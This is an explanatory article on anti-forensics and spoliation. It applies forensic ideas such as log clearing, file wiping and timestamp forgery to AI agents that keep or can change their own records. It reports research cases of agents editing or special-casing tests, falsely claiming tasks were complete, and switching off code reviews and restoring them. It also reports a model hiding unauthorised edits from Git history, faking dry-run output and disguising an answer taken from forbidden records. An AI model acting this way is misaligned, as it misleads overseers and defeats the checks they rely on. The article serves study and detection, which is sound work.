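# Anti-forensics and spoliation when the investigated party writes its own records

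## What are anti-forensics and spoliation, and what changes when the suspect keeps the records?

Anti-forensics is any attempt to make evidence unavailable or less useful to an investigation. Spoliation is a legal term for destroying, altering or losing evidence that a party had a duty to preserve. Both ideas were developed for human suspects and litigants, such as a burglar who wipes a phone or a company that lets its emails be deleted after a customer threatens to sue. They are now also relevant to AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools over many steps to complete a task. An agent often writes the account of its own work, and it can often change the files and logs that an investigator would use to check that account.

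*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives a small example. It set agents programming tasks in which some tests contradicted the written specification, so no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade the agents to modify the tests and required them to stop and point out any that looked wrong. When a test required two values to be different objects, one agent, running Claude Sonnet 3.7, rewrote the line to require the same object and added a comment justifying the change.

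Suppose the agent had then reported that all tests passed, and someone later investigated. If only the report survived, the investigator would know little beyond what the agent claimed. The altered test file would reveal more, but only if the investigator could compare it with an older copy, because on its own it looks like an ordinary test with a conversational comment. If a separate machine had logged each command, the investigator could establish that the test failed, the agent edited it, and it then passed, but would still have to infer the agent's reasons.

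All of this material is digital evidence, meaning data on a computer that bears on a question in dispute. An artifact is any trace that activity leaves on a computer, such as a file, a log line or a timestamp. A log is a list of events that a program records as they happen, and a timestamp is the date and time a computer attaches to a file or an event. Investigators rely heavily on timestamps because they cannot build a timeline without them, as Botas, Rodríguez and colleagues point out in *Counterfeiting and Defending the Digital Forensic Process*.

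Some terms are specific to agents. The operator is the person or organisation that runs an agent and keeps, or fails to keep, its records. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. During a run the agent makes tool calls, which are commands it sends to a tool, together with the output it gets back. The transcript is the stored sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs, and the scorer is the program or model that decides whether the run passed. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls a run a "trial" and a scorer a "grader", and uses "outcome" for the state of the world when the run ends. If an agent finishes by saying it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

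### A technique and a breach of duty

The definition of anti-forensics above follows Harris (2006), who complained that the field had no agreed definition and tried to supply one. His covers any attempts to "compromise the availability or usefulness of evidence". Conlan, Baggili and Breitinger (2016), in *Anti-forensics*, list his definition alongside thirteen others. Some are much narrower (one covers only hiding an intrusion), and some are closer to slogans. Harris's definition has the advantage of including evidence that survives but misleads, such as a forged log line.

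Definitions of anti-forensics differ on whether it requires intent. Okoye, Karim and colleagues, in *SoK*, reserve the term for deliberate actions. Conlan and colleagues also count tools not designed to obstruct investigators, including encryption and virtual private networks, because these can have the same effect. The difference matters with an AI agent because an investigator can usually establish what happened to a file long before establishing what, if anything, the agent was trying to achieve. It is safer to describe the effect on the evidence before arguing about purpose.

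Spoliation requires no special technique. In *West v. The Goodyear Tire & Rubber Company* (1999), reproduced on FindLaw, the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit defined it as "the destruction or significant alteration of evidence". The court's definition also covers failing to keep an object that someone else may need to prove a point in a lawsuit that has begun or could reasonably be expected. Ronald West, who ran a car repair shop, had sued two manufacturers after a tyre exploded while he was inflating it. A second tyre that he had mounted the same day was still inflated and might have shown whether he overfilled his tyres. A lawyer on West's side had someone deflate it for fear that it would burst. West also sold his tyre-mounting machine and air compressor the month before the manufacturers were due to inspect them. The manufacturers lost the chance to examine objects that mattered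 to their defence, even though nobody had wiped, forged or hidden anything.

Spoliation therefore depends on a duty to preserve evidence, which can begin before any lawsuit. Under Massachusetts law, the duty arises if a reasonable person in the same position would have realized that the evidence might matter to a likely dispute (*Section 1102 Spoliation or Destruction of Evidence*). Allman (2024), in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement*, includes reckless and negligent losses in his definition of spoliation, though what a court may do about them is a separate matter.

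Anti-forensics and spoliation overlap, but either can occur without the other. Someone who encrypts a private laptop when no dispute is in view may frustrate a future investigator without breaching any duty. A firm may commit spoliation if its server deletes old logs on schedule after a customer has threatened to sue, even if nobody tried to conceal anything. When an agent overwrites a log, the act may fit the definition of anti-forensics, but whether it is also spoliation depends on whether a person or organisation, most likely the operator, had a duty to keep that log.

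### Three kinds of record

What an investigator can learn from a record depends on who made it and on who could change it afterwards.

A self-written record is one written by the party it describes, such as an agent's completion report. On its own, it proves only that its author made a certain claim. To treat the claim as evidence of what happened, the investigator has to assume that the author knew what happened and reported it accurately, which is a poor assumption for current agents. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review collections of files and describe how they had scoped the review. They then checked the final reports against the recorded tool calls, using a lenient standard that counted a file as covered if a single line unique to it had reached the agent. Even so, agents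 missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Nobody had pressed the agents to lie, and every collection was small enough for the models to take in whole. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

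*MCAIR* (2026) puts the same comparison in symbols. Let $\phi_{exec}(x,\tau)$ be 1 if the recorded run $\tau$ supports the conclusion that the agent completed task $x$, and 0 if not. Let $\phi_{report}(x,R)$ be 1 if the final report $R$ claims or strongly implies completion, and 0 if not. A report is faithful when the two values match, so an honest admission of failure counts as faithful. The kind of unfaithful report that matters here has $\phi_{exec}=0$ and $\phi_{report}=1$. This definition assumes that $\tau$ is accurate. If the agent could edit the recorded run, both values might equal 1 for a task that it never finished.

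An alterable record is one that something else made but that the party it describes can change. Examples include a developer's tests in the agent's working folder and a file of test results saved on the same machine. Alone, such a record proves only what it contained when the investigator copied it. To use it as evidence of the past, the investigator has to assume that the party didn't change it, or find an earlier copy. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) calls the conduct in the opening case "test-oracle tampering", a term that covers changes to tests, expected outputs and anything else that serves as the standard of correctness.

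An edit to a test is weak evidence of tampering, however, because editing tests is a normal part of programming. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of coding agents' commits (saved sets of code changes) added or modified test files, against 13% of other commits. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), agents changed at least one test file in 37% of 1,259 fixes for slow software. Most of those 472 fixes added new test cases, and only three removed any. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (2026) describes a repair agent run by Google whose instructions allow it to update the expected values in a failing test. The old values are wrong if the program's behaviour was meant to change.

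In the opening case, Zhong and colleagues had planted a faulty check, and the agent's comment about how the programming language behaves was a reasonable objection to it. But the agent was wrong to override the check, because its instructions told it to stop and report the problem. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) likewise classes test-file editing as reward hacking (passing the checks by a route other than the intended work), even in runs where the final answer was correct. So an investigator who finds an altered test still has to determine separately whether the agent had permission to change it and whether the code works.

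An external log is a record that a system makes and stores beyond the reach of the party it describes. Botas and colleagues list storing data where an attacker cannot overwrite it among the known countermeasures to anti-forensics. On its own, an external log proves only that the logging system received a certain event at about a certain time. The investigator must still assume that the system was working, that its clock was right and that the agent could act only through the channel the system monitored. For example, a log of commands may show that an agent started a script but not what the script did.

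Whether a record is "external" also depends on which party is under investigation. An AI company's agent may be unable to alter a log on the company's server, which makes the log external in an inquiry into the agent. In a lawsuit against the company, the same log is alterable because the company's staff can edit it. A transcript can also combine text from several sources. The agent writes the reasoning and the final message, and other programs produce the tool outputs. Whether the agent could revise any of it depends on where the file is stored.

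### Integrity, completeness and truth

Calling a record "reliable" can mean several things. A record has integrity if nobody has changed it since it was made. It is complete if nothing that belongs in it is missing. It is true if the events it describes took place. Most technical protections for logs are designed to preserve integrity, and people can easily assume that an unchanged log is also true.

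A record can be protected from tampering and still be false. In one of the test suites that Advani (2026) analysed in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, agents carry out errands in simulated email, payment and shopping apps, then write a status, "success" or "fail", straight into a database. A separate program then inspects the apps. Among 1,879 failed runs in which the agent had filed a status, 1,425 of the entries read "success". Those runs came from models that are now old, such as GPT-4o, so the rate is no guide to present agents, but locking such a database against later edits would still preserve any false entries the agent had written.

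A record can mislead even when every line in it is true. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes agents that had to get existing software running and found that a component it needed was missing. In some cases the tests passed only because the agent had created a replacement for the component. A log entry recording the pass would be accurate, but a reader who concluded from it that the software now runs with its proper components would be wrong.

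Gaps in the records can hide misconduct, but they can also make a blameless agent look guilty. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions for breakdowns between developers and agents. Checking a sample by hand, they found that the model sometimes classified the agent as at fault because the chat log lacked a file or tool call that would have explained its behaviour. They added a second round of checking, which discarded nearly half of the candidate episodes for this and other reasons. Smyth and colleagues had to guard against a similar error. Some of their agents delegated reading to helper agents, whose activity the software stored separately. Without those extra records, a file that a helper had read would have looked unread.

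This problem predates AI. Companies have always kept their own accounts, and police officers have always written their own reports. So an auditor compares a company's ledger with statements from its bank, and a court can compare an officer's report with camera footage or bystander testimony. The outside source may also be wrong, but it is less likely to be wrong in the same way and for the same reason.

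Advani's results suggest that outside checks may also change how agents report. In simulated airline and retail service, 45% and 47% of failed runs ended with the agent claiming a success that the database did not confirm. In simulated telecom support, where the simulated customer could independently check the result, the figure was 3%. But this is only one setting, and it also differed from the others in other ways. Advani wants more such environments before treating verification as the cause.

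## How are digital records destroyed, altered or planted, and what traces does that leave?

The most widely used classification of anti-forensic techniques, which Marcus Rogers proposed in 2006, has four categories. Data hiding puts evidence where an examiner is unlikely to find it or be able to read it. Artifact wiping destroys traces of activity. Trail obfuscation leaves traces that confuse or mislead, such as false timestamps. The fourth category is attacks on forensic tools and processes. *A Review Study on Anti-Forensic Techniques and Their Detection in Digital Forensics* (Prakash, 2026) gives the example of a compressed file that expands until the examiner's software crashes.

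Harris instead classified techniques by whether they destroy evidence, hide it, eliminate its source or counterfeit it. Eliminating the source means preventing a record from being created, for example by switching off a log in advance. Rogers has no separate category for this. The distinction matters for AI agents because an investigator who finds no log has to ask whether someone deleted it or the system never made one.

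Conlan and colleagues collected 308 anti-forensic tools and used them to divide Rogers's categories more finely. They also added a category, "possible indications of anti-forensic activity", for ordinary software, such as encryption programs, that falls under their broad definition. Even specialised tools can be hard to recognise. The team computed hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents) for 2,780 installation files from 191 of the tools, and only 423 appeared in the US government's reference library of known software.

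Recent research has focused more on forgery than on erasure. *Understanding Anti-Forensics Concepts and Research Practices Across Forensic Subdomains* (Schneider, Ramming and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 publications and found 42 on falsifying or manipulating data, against 19 on wiping. Okoye and colleagues found a similar pattern in 197 studies, which mentioned data fabrication 146 times and file wiping 57 times. These figures reflect what researchers study, so they don't show that criminals now prefer forgery. Of the 197 studies, 83 were about images, video and audio, where forgery is a large topic.

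### Log clearing

When someone clears a log, an examiner loses its entries and the order of events they documented, but the clearing may itself leave a record. Palmbach and Breitinger (2020), in *Artifacts for Detecting Timestamp Manipulation in NTFS on Windows and Their Reliability*, found that when a user clears the Application or System log, Windows writes a new entry, event 104, with the time and the user's name. Windows also records the clearing of its Security log, which covers logins and similar activity. Such an entry is good evidence that someone cleared the log, but it doesn't show what the log contained.

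Removing a few lines is harder to notice. Many logs number their entries, so if entry 4,131 comes directly after entry 4,117, thirteen are missing. A crash or a damaged disk can also cause a gap. If entries aren't numbered, Prakash suggests comparing the log with the machine's normal pattern of use. If an office computer shows no logins on a working day, that is worth asking about, although its user may have been ill.

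The best remedy for a cleared log is a copy on another machine, and people who tamper with evidence worry about such copies. In *Strategies and Challenges of Timestamp Tampering*, Vanini and colleagues (2025) gave ten computer science students two weeks to falsify the history of a running Windows computer. In the scenario, a suspect read an email explaining that a code word meant illegal material, then searched for the word and downloaded pictures. The students had to make the search appear to come first, which would suggest that the suspect hadn't known what the word meant. Three decided not to alter the email because the mail server might hold an unaltered copy. Two considered deleting the Windows event logs but didn't because an empty log would look too suspicious.

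### File wiping

Deleting a file usually just marks its space as free in the file system (the part of an operating system that organises files on a disk), and the contents stay there until something else overwrites them. Wiping a file deliberately overwrites its contents.

How much an examiner can recover after a plain deletion depends heavily on the tool. In *Static forensic analysis of file carving on SSDs*, researchers tried to recover 88 lost files from two solid-state drives, counting a file as recovered only if its hash matched the original. The program Foremost restored 46 files, and Autopsy restored 81. An examiner who used only Foremost might have suspected that someone had wiped the other 42, although at least 35 of them were recoverable.

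A deleted file's contents can survive even when standard tools can't rebuild the file. *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026) describes an experiment in which such tools failed to recover a deleted program from a small Linux disk image. The researchers then scanned the whole image as a plain stream of data and found a distinctive table from the program with all 128 values intact, which was possible because they knew what to search for.

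A successful wipe removes a file's contents but often leaves information about the file. NTFS, the standard Windows file system, keeps a record of every file in a central table, along with journals of recent changes. *Towards detecting digital criminal activities using file system analysis* tested several wiping methods and found evidence in the table and in two journals that the wiped files had existed. Some wiping tools rename a file repeatedly before deleting it. *NTFS artefacts for investigators* (2025), a practitioner's guide, describes a constructed case in which the file's name became "AAA.AAA", then "BBB.BBB" and so on. An analyst can look for this pattern in a journal.

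A wiping program leaves its own traces. Windows creates a "prefetch" file when a program first runs, to speed up later starts. According to Palmbach and Breitinger, this file holds the times of the last eight runs and stays on the disk after the user removes the program. Conlan and colleagues report that Matthew Geiger tested wiping tools in 2005 and found that every one had significant shortfalls and left a recognisable fingerprint. Horsman later catalogued the marks that eight free wiping tools left on two file systems in *Digital Tool Marks (DTMs)*. Hosgor tested a broader selection of anti-forensic tools in *Detection and Mitigation of Anti-Forensics Using Forensic Tools* (2018) and concluded that their effectiveness varied considerably.

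Most of those tests are old, and operating systems have changed since. Schwietert and Hilgert (2026), in *Mind the Slack?*, found that the default file systems of Windows 11, macOS Sequoia and Linux left nothing in file slack, the unused space at the end of the last block that a file occupies, in any scenario they tested. Textbooks have long treated this space as a place to find remnants of earlier files. They tested 12 file-system implementations by writing recognisable data to a disk, deleting or shortening the file, reusing the space and looking for leftovers.

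Older and less common file systems behaved differently. FAT32, which many memory sticks use, kept part of the old data on both Windows and Linux. Two Linux file systems, Btrfs and ZFS, write a changed block to a new place, so the old block stayed on the disk until something reused the space. The researchers worked on disk images, and a real solid-state drive may clear freed blocks itself and leave even less. Ordinary copying lost the slack data in every configuration they tested. An investigator who copies files from a suspect's disk instead of imaging the whole disk can therefore lose evidence that the suspect never touched.

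### Timestamp alteration

NTFS keeps two sets of four timestamps for each file, which record when the file was created, last modified and last accessed, and when its record in the central table last changed. Users normally see the dates in the first set. Windows copies the first set into the second only when a file is created, renamed or moved. A program that alters the visible dates may therefore leave the second set unchanged, and MITRE's *Cross-Platform Behavioral Detection of File Timestomping via Metadata Tampering* (2025) lists a mismatch between the sets as a sign of tampering.

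Some tools can change both sets of timestamps, so there may be no mismatch to find. Palmbach and Breitinger therefore looked for other evidence. On a Windows 10 virtual machine, they used three timestamp-altering tools on one file each and gave all three files a visible date of 1 March 2019 at 18:31:58. The change journal, which lists the type and time of changes to files, had an entry for each file on the afternoon of 2 March, matching the time its tool had run. The event log also showed that nobody had been logged in at 18:31 on 1 March. A second journal, which Windows uses to recover from crashes, held both the old and new dates for only one of the three files.

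The change journal exposed all three alterations, but the test was favourable because the researchers had switched the journal on beforehand and knew which files to check. They then tried to get rid of the evidence, and none of the five sources they had examined withstood the attempt, though deleting the change journal left a new entry in the event log, number 3079. Some of the evidence would have disappeared anyway, since the crash-recovery journal holds only about two or three hours of normal activity before new entries overwrite old ones.

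False dates also have many innocent causes:

- Copying a file from another computer usually preserves its original date, as *Exploratory Analysis of File System Metadata for Rapid Investigation of Security Incidents* (2020) points out.
- Kroll's *How to identify timestomping with KAPE* mentions people who use timestamp tools to give old downloads back the 1996 dates that they lost in successive moves.
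- A date of 1 January 1970 may only mean that a program never set the timestamp, because many systems count time from that day.
- Malware authors falsify the date on which they built a program to hide how long they have been working on it. But *Trouble With Time* (2026) notes that a build machine can also stamp the wrong date if its owner keeps restoring it from a saved state with an old clock. The same could happen to an AI agent whose operator restores its virtual machine before each run.

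These innocent causes make automated checks unreliable. Suppose a disk holds 100,000 files and someone has altered the dates of ten. A check that catches all ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 110 files, about 100 of them wrongly.

Investigators may still be able to recover the order of events when a device's clock is wrong. *Forensic Analysis of the HackRF One with PortaPack Mayhem Firmware* (2026) describes a radio device that moved its date forward by one day every time it started, whatever the real date was. Two of its recordings sat in memory card space that had belonged to a file copied to the card on 23 August 2024 and later deleted. The next block held a file that a computer had written on 17 September. Because the card filled its space in a predictable order, the investigators could tell that the two recordings were made between those dates.

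### A worked example

Suppose a company shipped a product on 10 March. It now produces a test report from one of its Windows computers to prove that it tested the product before shipping it. The times below are invented.

| Record | Date and time |
|---|---|
| Visible creation date | 3 March, 09:12:00 |
| Visible "record changed" time | 3 March, 09:12:00 |
| Creation date in the second set | 14 March, 16:40:05 |
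| Journal entry: file created | 14 March, 16:40:05 |
| Journal entry: file's details changed | 14 March, 16:52:31 |

The second set copies the first, so the visible creation date must once have read 14 March, unless someone forged the second set directly. The journal independently records the file's creation at the same time, to the second. Something later changed the visible date to 3 March, and the entry at 16:52:31 most likely records that change. The entry isn't proof on its own, because the journal records that a file's details changed but not the old or new values. However, any such change should also have moved the "record changed" time to 14 March. It still reads 3 March, a discrepancy that Palmbach and Breitinger treated as a strong sign of alteration when they saw it in their own test.

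An examiner can therefore conclude that the file did not arrive on this disk on its visible date, and that something probably backdated it about twelve minutes after it arrived. If the computer's clock was wrong that afternoon, the true date may differ, but the order of the two journal entries would be the same.

An employee may still have written the report on a laptop on 3 March, moved it to this computer on 14 March and used a tool to restore the original date. These records don't show who changed the date or whether the test took place. A copy attached to a 4 March email, on a mail server the company didn't control, would strongly support the company. A revision history in the document that began on 14 March would count against the company, although people also paste old text into new documents.

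### Planted artifacts

Someone who plants evidence may leave every genuine record in place and add a false one. Schneider and colleagues describe two papers on false alibis, which showed how a person could automate activity on a computer so that someone would later seem to have been using it. The papers were meant to warn lawyers against relying on digital evidence alone. Photographs can also be falsified this way. Every camera sensor leaves a faint pattern of noise in its pictures, which examiners use to match a picture to a camera. In an experiment that Schneider and colleagues also describe, researchers removed one camera's pattern from a picture and inserted another's. The picture then matched the wrong camera more closely than it had originally matched the right one.

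A planted artifact can usually be detected because it is inconsistent with the data around it. Real activity leaves many connected traces. A download can show up in the browser's history, cookies and cache, and in the dates of the saved file. The students in Vanini and colleagues' study found it hard to keep all of these consistent. One accidentally gave every entry the same time, and others forgot some of the file dates. Databases made this harder because they number and store entries in order of arrival, so an entry with a false time can be out of sequence.

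Planted evidence is harder to handle than missing evidence. An investigator who finds a gap knows something is missing and can look elsewhere, but one who finds a false record may believe it and stop looking. The false record may also incriminate an innocent person. To expose it, the investigator has to show that the recorded event never happened, which normally takes a second source that would have registered the event if it had. Finding one forgery also casts doubt on every other record the forger could have altered, including the true ones. An AI agent creates the same problems when it writes a convincing log of a test it never ran, and it can do so with very little effort.

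Investigators therefore need to know how hard each record would have been to falsify. *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction* (Vanini et al., 2024) proposes a system for scoring this and lists factors that make tampering harder, including remote copies, many linked records, integrity checks and restricted permissions. Two records that agree do little to corroborate each other if one person could easily have edited both.

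### Does tampering always leave traces?

Practitioners often claim that deleting digital records leaves traces. Prakash writes that deleted keys in the Windows registry, a database of settings, "always leave recoverable remnants". DSCI (2026), an Indian data-security body, makes the milder claim that removing all traces of activity from a Windows system is "extremely difficult".

The claim that tampering always leaves a trace can mean that tampering always changes something when it happens, that some trace is still there when an investigator arrives, or that the investigator will find the trace and read it correctly. The first is plausible on a running computer. Vanini and colleagues call the traces of the tampering itself "second-order traces", and every attempt to remove them creates more. One student gave up on removing them because it "would be practically impossible and would continue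 indefinitely". An AI agent also normally works on a running system, so its commands can leave such traces.

Deleting records doesn't always leave clear traces. Schwietert and Hilgert found that a classic source of remnants has disappeared from the default desktop file systems. Palmbach and Breitinger observed that a user can delete a single prefetch file, which makes the loss hard to notice because the others remain. They recovered fragments of one such deleted file, but not the list of times the program had run. An agent's traces may disappear even sooner if the operator discards its temporary environment when the run ends.

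A deeper problem with the claim is survivorship bias, which means drawing conclusions only from cases that passed some filter. Concealment that succeeds completely never becomes a known case. Suppose people wipe evidence from 100 computers, and 70 of the wipes go unnoticed while traces expose the other 30. Someone reviewing the known cases would find traces in all of them and might conclude that wiping always fails, even though it succeeded 70% of the time. Vanini and colleagues cite the dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart as proof that even state-level attackers leave traces. The dispute shows that some do, but a state that left no traces would not appear among the known cases.

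The same bias can affect a review of published research. Okoye and colleagues found 27 studies that had tested an anti-forensic technique on mobile phones. They kept the 18 that reported recoverable leftovers and excluded nine "without measurable residual outcomes". From the 18 they gathered 93 leftovers and concluded that anti-forensics on phones "rarely achieves complete erasure". The leftovers are a useful guide to where to search, since 48 were in apps' private storage and 27 in areas that the operating system controls. They can't show how often erasure fails, because the review included only studies that had found leftovers. The nine excluded studies may include complete erasures, or their researchers may not have looked for leftovers.

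Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem because the experimenter knows what happened. A fair test would give examiners a mix of altered and untouched computers without telling them which were which, and would measure both missed tampering and false accusations. According to Vanini and colleagues, a few earlier studies had some participants forge evidence and others try to tell the forgeries from originals, and the results suggest that convincing forgery is harder than people expect. Those forgers had full control of a disk that wasn't running, an advantage most real tamperers lack. Vanini and colleagues' own study examined how students approached the task and didn't measure how many of the ten forgeries an examiner would catch.

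### Who used the tool, and why?

A trace of a wiping tool shows that the tool was on the computer and perhaps when it ran, but linking it to a person takes more evidence. *NTFS Analysis*, Portland State University's teaching material on Windows disks, advises that an investigator who finds files can truthfully say only that "someone with access to this computer placed these files here". The same caution applies to evidence that a program ran.

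Courts can also ask for a closer connection. *Identification of data wiping tools* (2023) recounts a South Korean case about illegal surveillance of civilians by the Prime Minister's Office. The court accepted the use of a wiping tool as proof that documents had been concealed only after the tool was shown to be identical to the program installed on the PC. This match ties the wiping to a program on one machine, but investigators still need login records or witnesses to tie it to a user. That is harder if an agent runs under a developer's account, because either of them could have produced a log entry with the account's name.

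Why someone ran a disk cleaner is a separate question. People use cleaners to free up space, protect their privacy or prepare a computer for sale, and some cleaners run on a schedule without anyone thinking about them. Timing can help distinguish routine use from deliberate destruction. If a cleaner has run every month for two years, its latest run means little. If someone installed it the evening after learning of an investigation, ran it once on a single folder and then removed it, an innocent explanation is much harder to believe.

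## What have AI agents done to the evidence about their own work?

AI agents often tamper with evidence in the middle of a task, because the file they change also determines whether the task passes, whereas people usually do it afterward, once they have something to hide. This makes tampering by agents easier to study, since researchers can set an agent a task and count how often it tampers with the files around it.

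Measured rates of misconduct depend on how often agents have a reason to cheat. In an experiment built to tempt agents, every run offers one, and rates can exceed 50%. In ordinary use most runs don't, and the worst conduct appears in about 2% of sessions. Reviews of real sessions also miss any concealment that fooled the reviewer. An experiment can avoid this problem by using tasks that agents can pass only by cheating, so that every pass is proof of it.

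### Editing and disabling tests

Zhong and colleagues built ImpossibleBench from two existing collections of programming tasks: self-contained puzzles from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real, multi-file software from SWE-bench. They made two impossible versions of each task. The "one-off" version changes the expected answer in a single test, and the "conflicting" version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. An agent can pass these tasks only by cheating, so the share it passes is its cheating rate. For SWE-bench, the team also ran the known correct fix against the altered tests and dropped any task where the fix passed. The final sets had 349 SWE-bench tasks and 103 LiveCodeBench tasks in each version.

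GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 on 49%. The models cheated much less on the puzzles, and GPT-5 did so on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. All these models are now old, but the experiment also showed what affects how often models cheat.

Those figures come from a strict prompt that told agents to stop and report any flawed test. Under a looser prompt, which still forbade changing the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting puzzles, compared with 1% under the strict one. o3 cheated on 33% of them even under the strict prompt. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Letting agents submit a phrase that handed the task to a person helped more there, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Opus 4.1's rate changed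 much less.

The evidence an investigator would find depends on how the agent cheated. Rewriting the tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5 and o3 also used methods that left the test files unchanged, such as "special-casing", in which the program gives the expected answer only for the exact case in the test. Comparing the old and new test files would expose the rewriting but not the special-casing.

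Zhong and colleagues then restricted agents' access to the tests. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating almost to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks. Performance on those tasks recovered when agents could read the tests but not change them. Read-only access worked well against Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. It didn't stop special-casing, because an agent only has to read a test to write code that fits it.

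Two language models that read the transcripts afterwards detected 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles. On SWE-bench, Claude Sonnet 4 detected 42–50% and Claude Opus 4 detected 57–65%. In one case that Opus 4 missed, the agent was asked to stop a program from relying on outdated settings, but the impossible test required the program to prefer them. The agent followed the test and called the change "backward compatibility", and Opus 4 accepted this explanation.

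*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) ran the impossible puzzles on newer models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%. These rates aren't comparable with the 2025 ones because the rules and number of attempts differed. Every cheat special-cased the tests, and none left an edited test behind, although the set-up allowed edits. An investigator who checked only whether the test files had changed would have missed every cheat.

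In 16 of the 55 successful cheats in Ghosh's main study, the special case was already in the first version of the code, written before the agent had run any test. A run of failed attempts did not make cheating more likely. This analysis was exploratory, but it counts against the idea that agents cheat only after honest work has failed.

Editing a test most closely resembles Rogers's fourth category, attacks on forensic tools and processes, because a test is a measuring instrument as well as a record. It is more like recalibrating a breathalyser than shredding its printout. The damage can last, since every later check of the code will use the altered test. But it is easier to undo than tampering with a breathalyser, because a breath test can't be repeated the next morning, when the driver is sober. If an old copy of the edited test survives, an investigator can still run it on the agent's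 code and repeat the measurement.

An agent can also skip a test without editing it. *The Verification Horizon* counts skipped tests as tampering with the standard of correctness, but warns that programmers sometimes have a legitimate reason to skip them, such as an incompatible system. The investigator has to find out whether such a reason existed.

Agents sometimes target the scorer itself. Zhong and colleagues cite a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which o3 altered the function that gave the scorer the time. This is the closest thing in these studies to a falsified timestamp. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, describes an attack on a scorer that was also a language model. After the scorer rejected its work several times, an early version of Mythos Preview added text meant to make the scorer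 accept it. Anthropic saw fewer than ten such instances and thought the attempt unlikely to fool most models.

### Switching off reviews

Real projects have safeguards besides tests, such as automatic checks on new code and rules requiring a colleague to approve it. In 2026 Transluce, an AI research organisation, studied how often agents weaken these safeguards in real work. It examined 8,600 sessions from its own staff's use of agents and from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions by open-source developers. A language model checked each transcript against a written definition and rated a case severe if the conduct was flagrant or its consequences were serious. For every session rated severe, a second model produced the strongest defence of the agent and could overturn the verdict.

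The team used the term "monitor evasion" for weakening a review or check without the user's permission, and found severe cases in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. An agent that openly announced what it was doing still counted, so the 1.9% isn't a rate of concealment. Almost half of the severe cases came from one developer's sessions, possibly because that developer's instructions contained explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no check to evade, so the rate among sessions with a check must be higher.

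In one session, an AI agent was working on a project that required a colleague's approval and a passing check before new code could enter the main version. The agent told the user "Merging now", removed both requirements, added its code and immediately put the requirements back. Anyone who looked at the project's settings later would have found both requirements in place. Only a record of the changes, such as the transcript, could show that they had been off when the agent added its code.

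This resembles switching off a log in advance, which Harris classed as eliminating the source of evidence. Here, the missing evidence is a colleague's judgement of the code, which was never made. But the agents' stated motives were usually mundane. They described skipping a check as "pragmatic", or the change as too small to need one. They often claimed that a failing test had nothing to do with their work, but they seldom checked, so the researchers couldn't tell whether most of those claims were true.

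In several sessions, the agent doing the work wrote the entries in an execution log that the project's rules reserved for independent reviewer agents. A reader would have mistaken the agent's own account for an independent one.

### Deleting failures and hiding output

Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand transcripts from the training of Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model, like its predecessors, sometimes deleted failing tests instead of fixing the bug. Anthropic gives no separate rate for this behavior.

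Deletion by an agent corresponds to wiping in forensics, but an investigator can often recreate what the agent deleted. If the code still has the fault and a copy of the test survives, rerunning the test will reproduce the failure. Nobody can regenerate a wiped phone log this way. Rerunning also doesn't work for events that happen only once, such as a reply from an outside service that has since changed.

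Programmers routinely ask agents to delete obsolete tests, temporary files and old output, so a deletion on its own is weak evidence of concealment. It is more suspicious if the file recorded a failure that the agent's report left out.

In one case, a user had told an early version of Mythos Preview to take only read-only actions, but it needed information that it could get only by posting a comment on GitHub, a site where developers share code. It wrote a command that would have posted the comment, hidden the real output and displayed a false message that this was a dry run. The software blocked the command, and the model then claimed that it had been an accident. Had the command run, someone who read only the output would have believed that the agent had posted nothing, though a careful reader of the command itself would have seen that it posted a comment.

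### Rewriting files and version history

Most software projects keep their history in a program called Git. Each Git commit stores a snapshot of the files, its author, a message and the fingerprints of the commits before it.

An agent that rewrites this history usually doesn't destroy the old version immediately. Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) that deleting a branch or resetting a project to an earlier commit only changes which commits Git can reach from its named pointers. The commits stay in storage until Git clears them out, and by default it keeps recent ones and any still in its list of past pointer positions. Much as with a deleted file on a disk, the contents remain for a time, though they are hard for an investigator to see.

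Investigators can't recover an edit from a version history that never recorded it. During internal testing at Anthropic, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to change. It then took further steps to keep the edits from appearing in the project's Git history.

Anthropic counts this among a few instances, in under 0.001% of interactions, in which early versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. In another episode, the model had instructions not to read the database records that held the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote a search so broad that it returned the answer. The model submitted that answer without mentioning how it had got it, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight".

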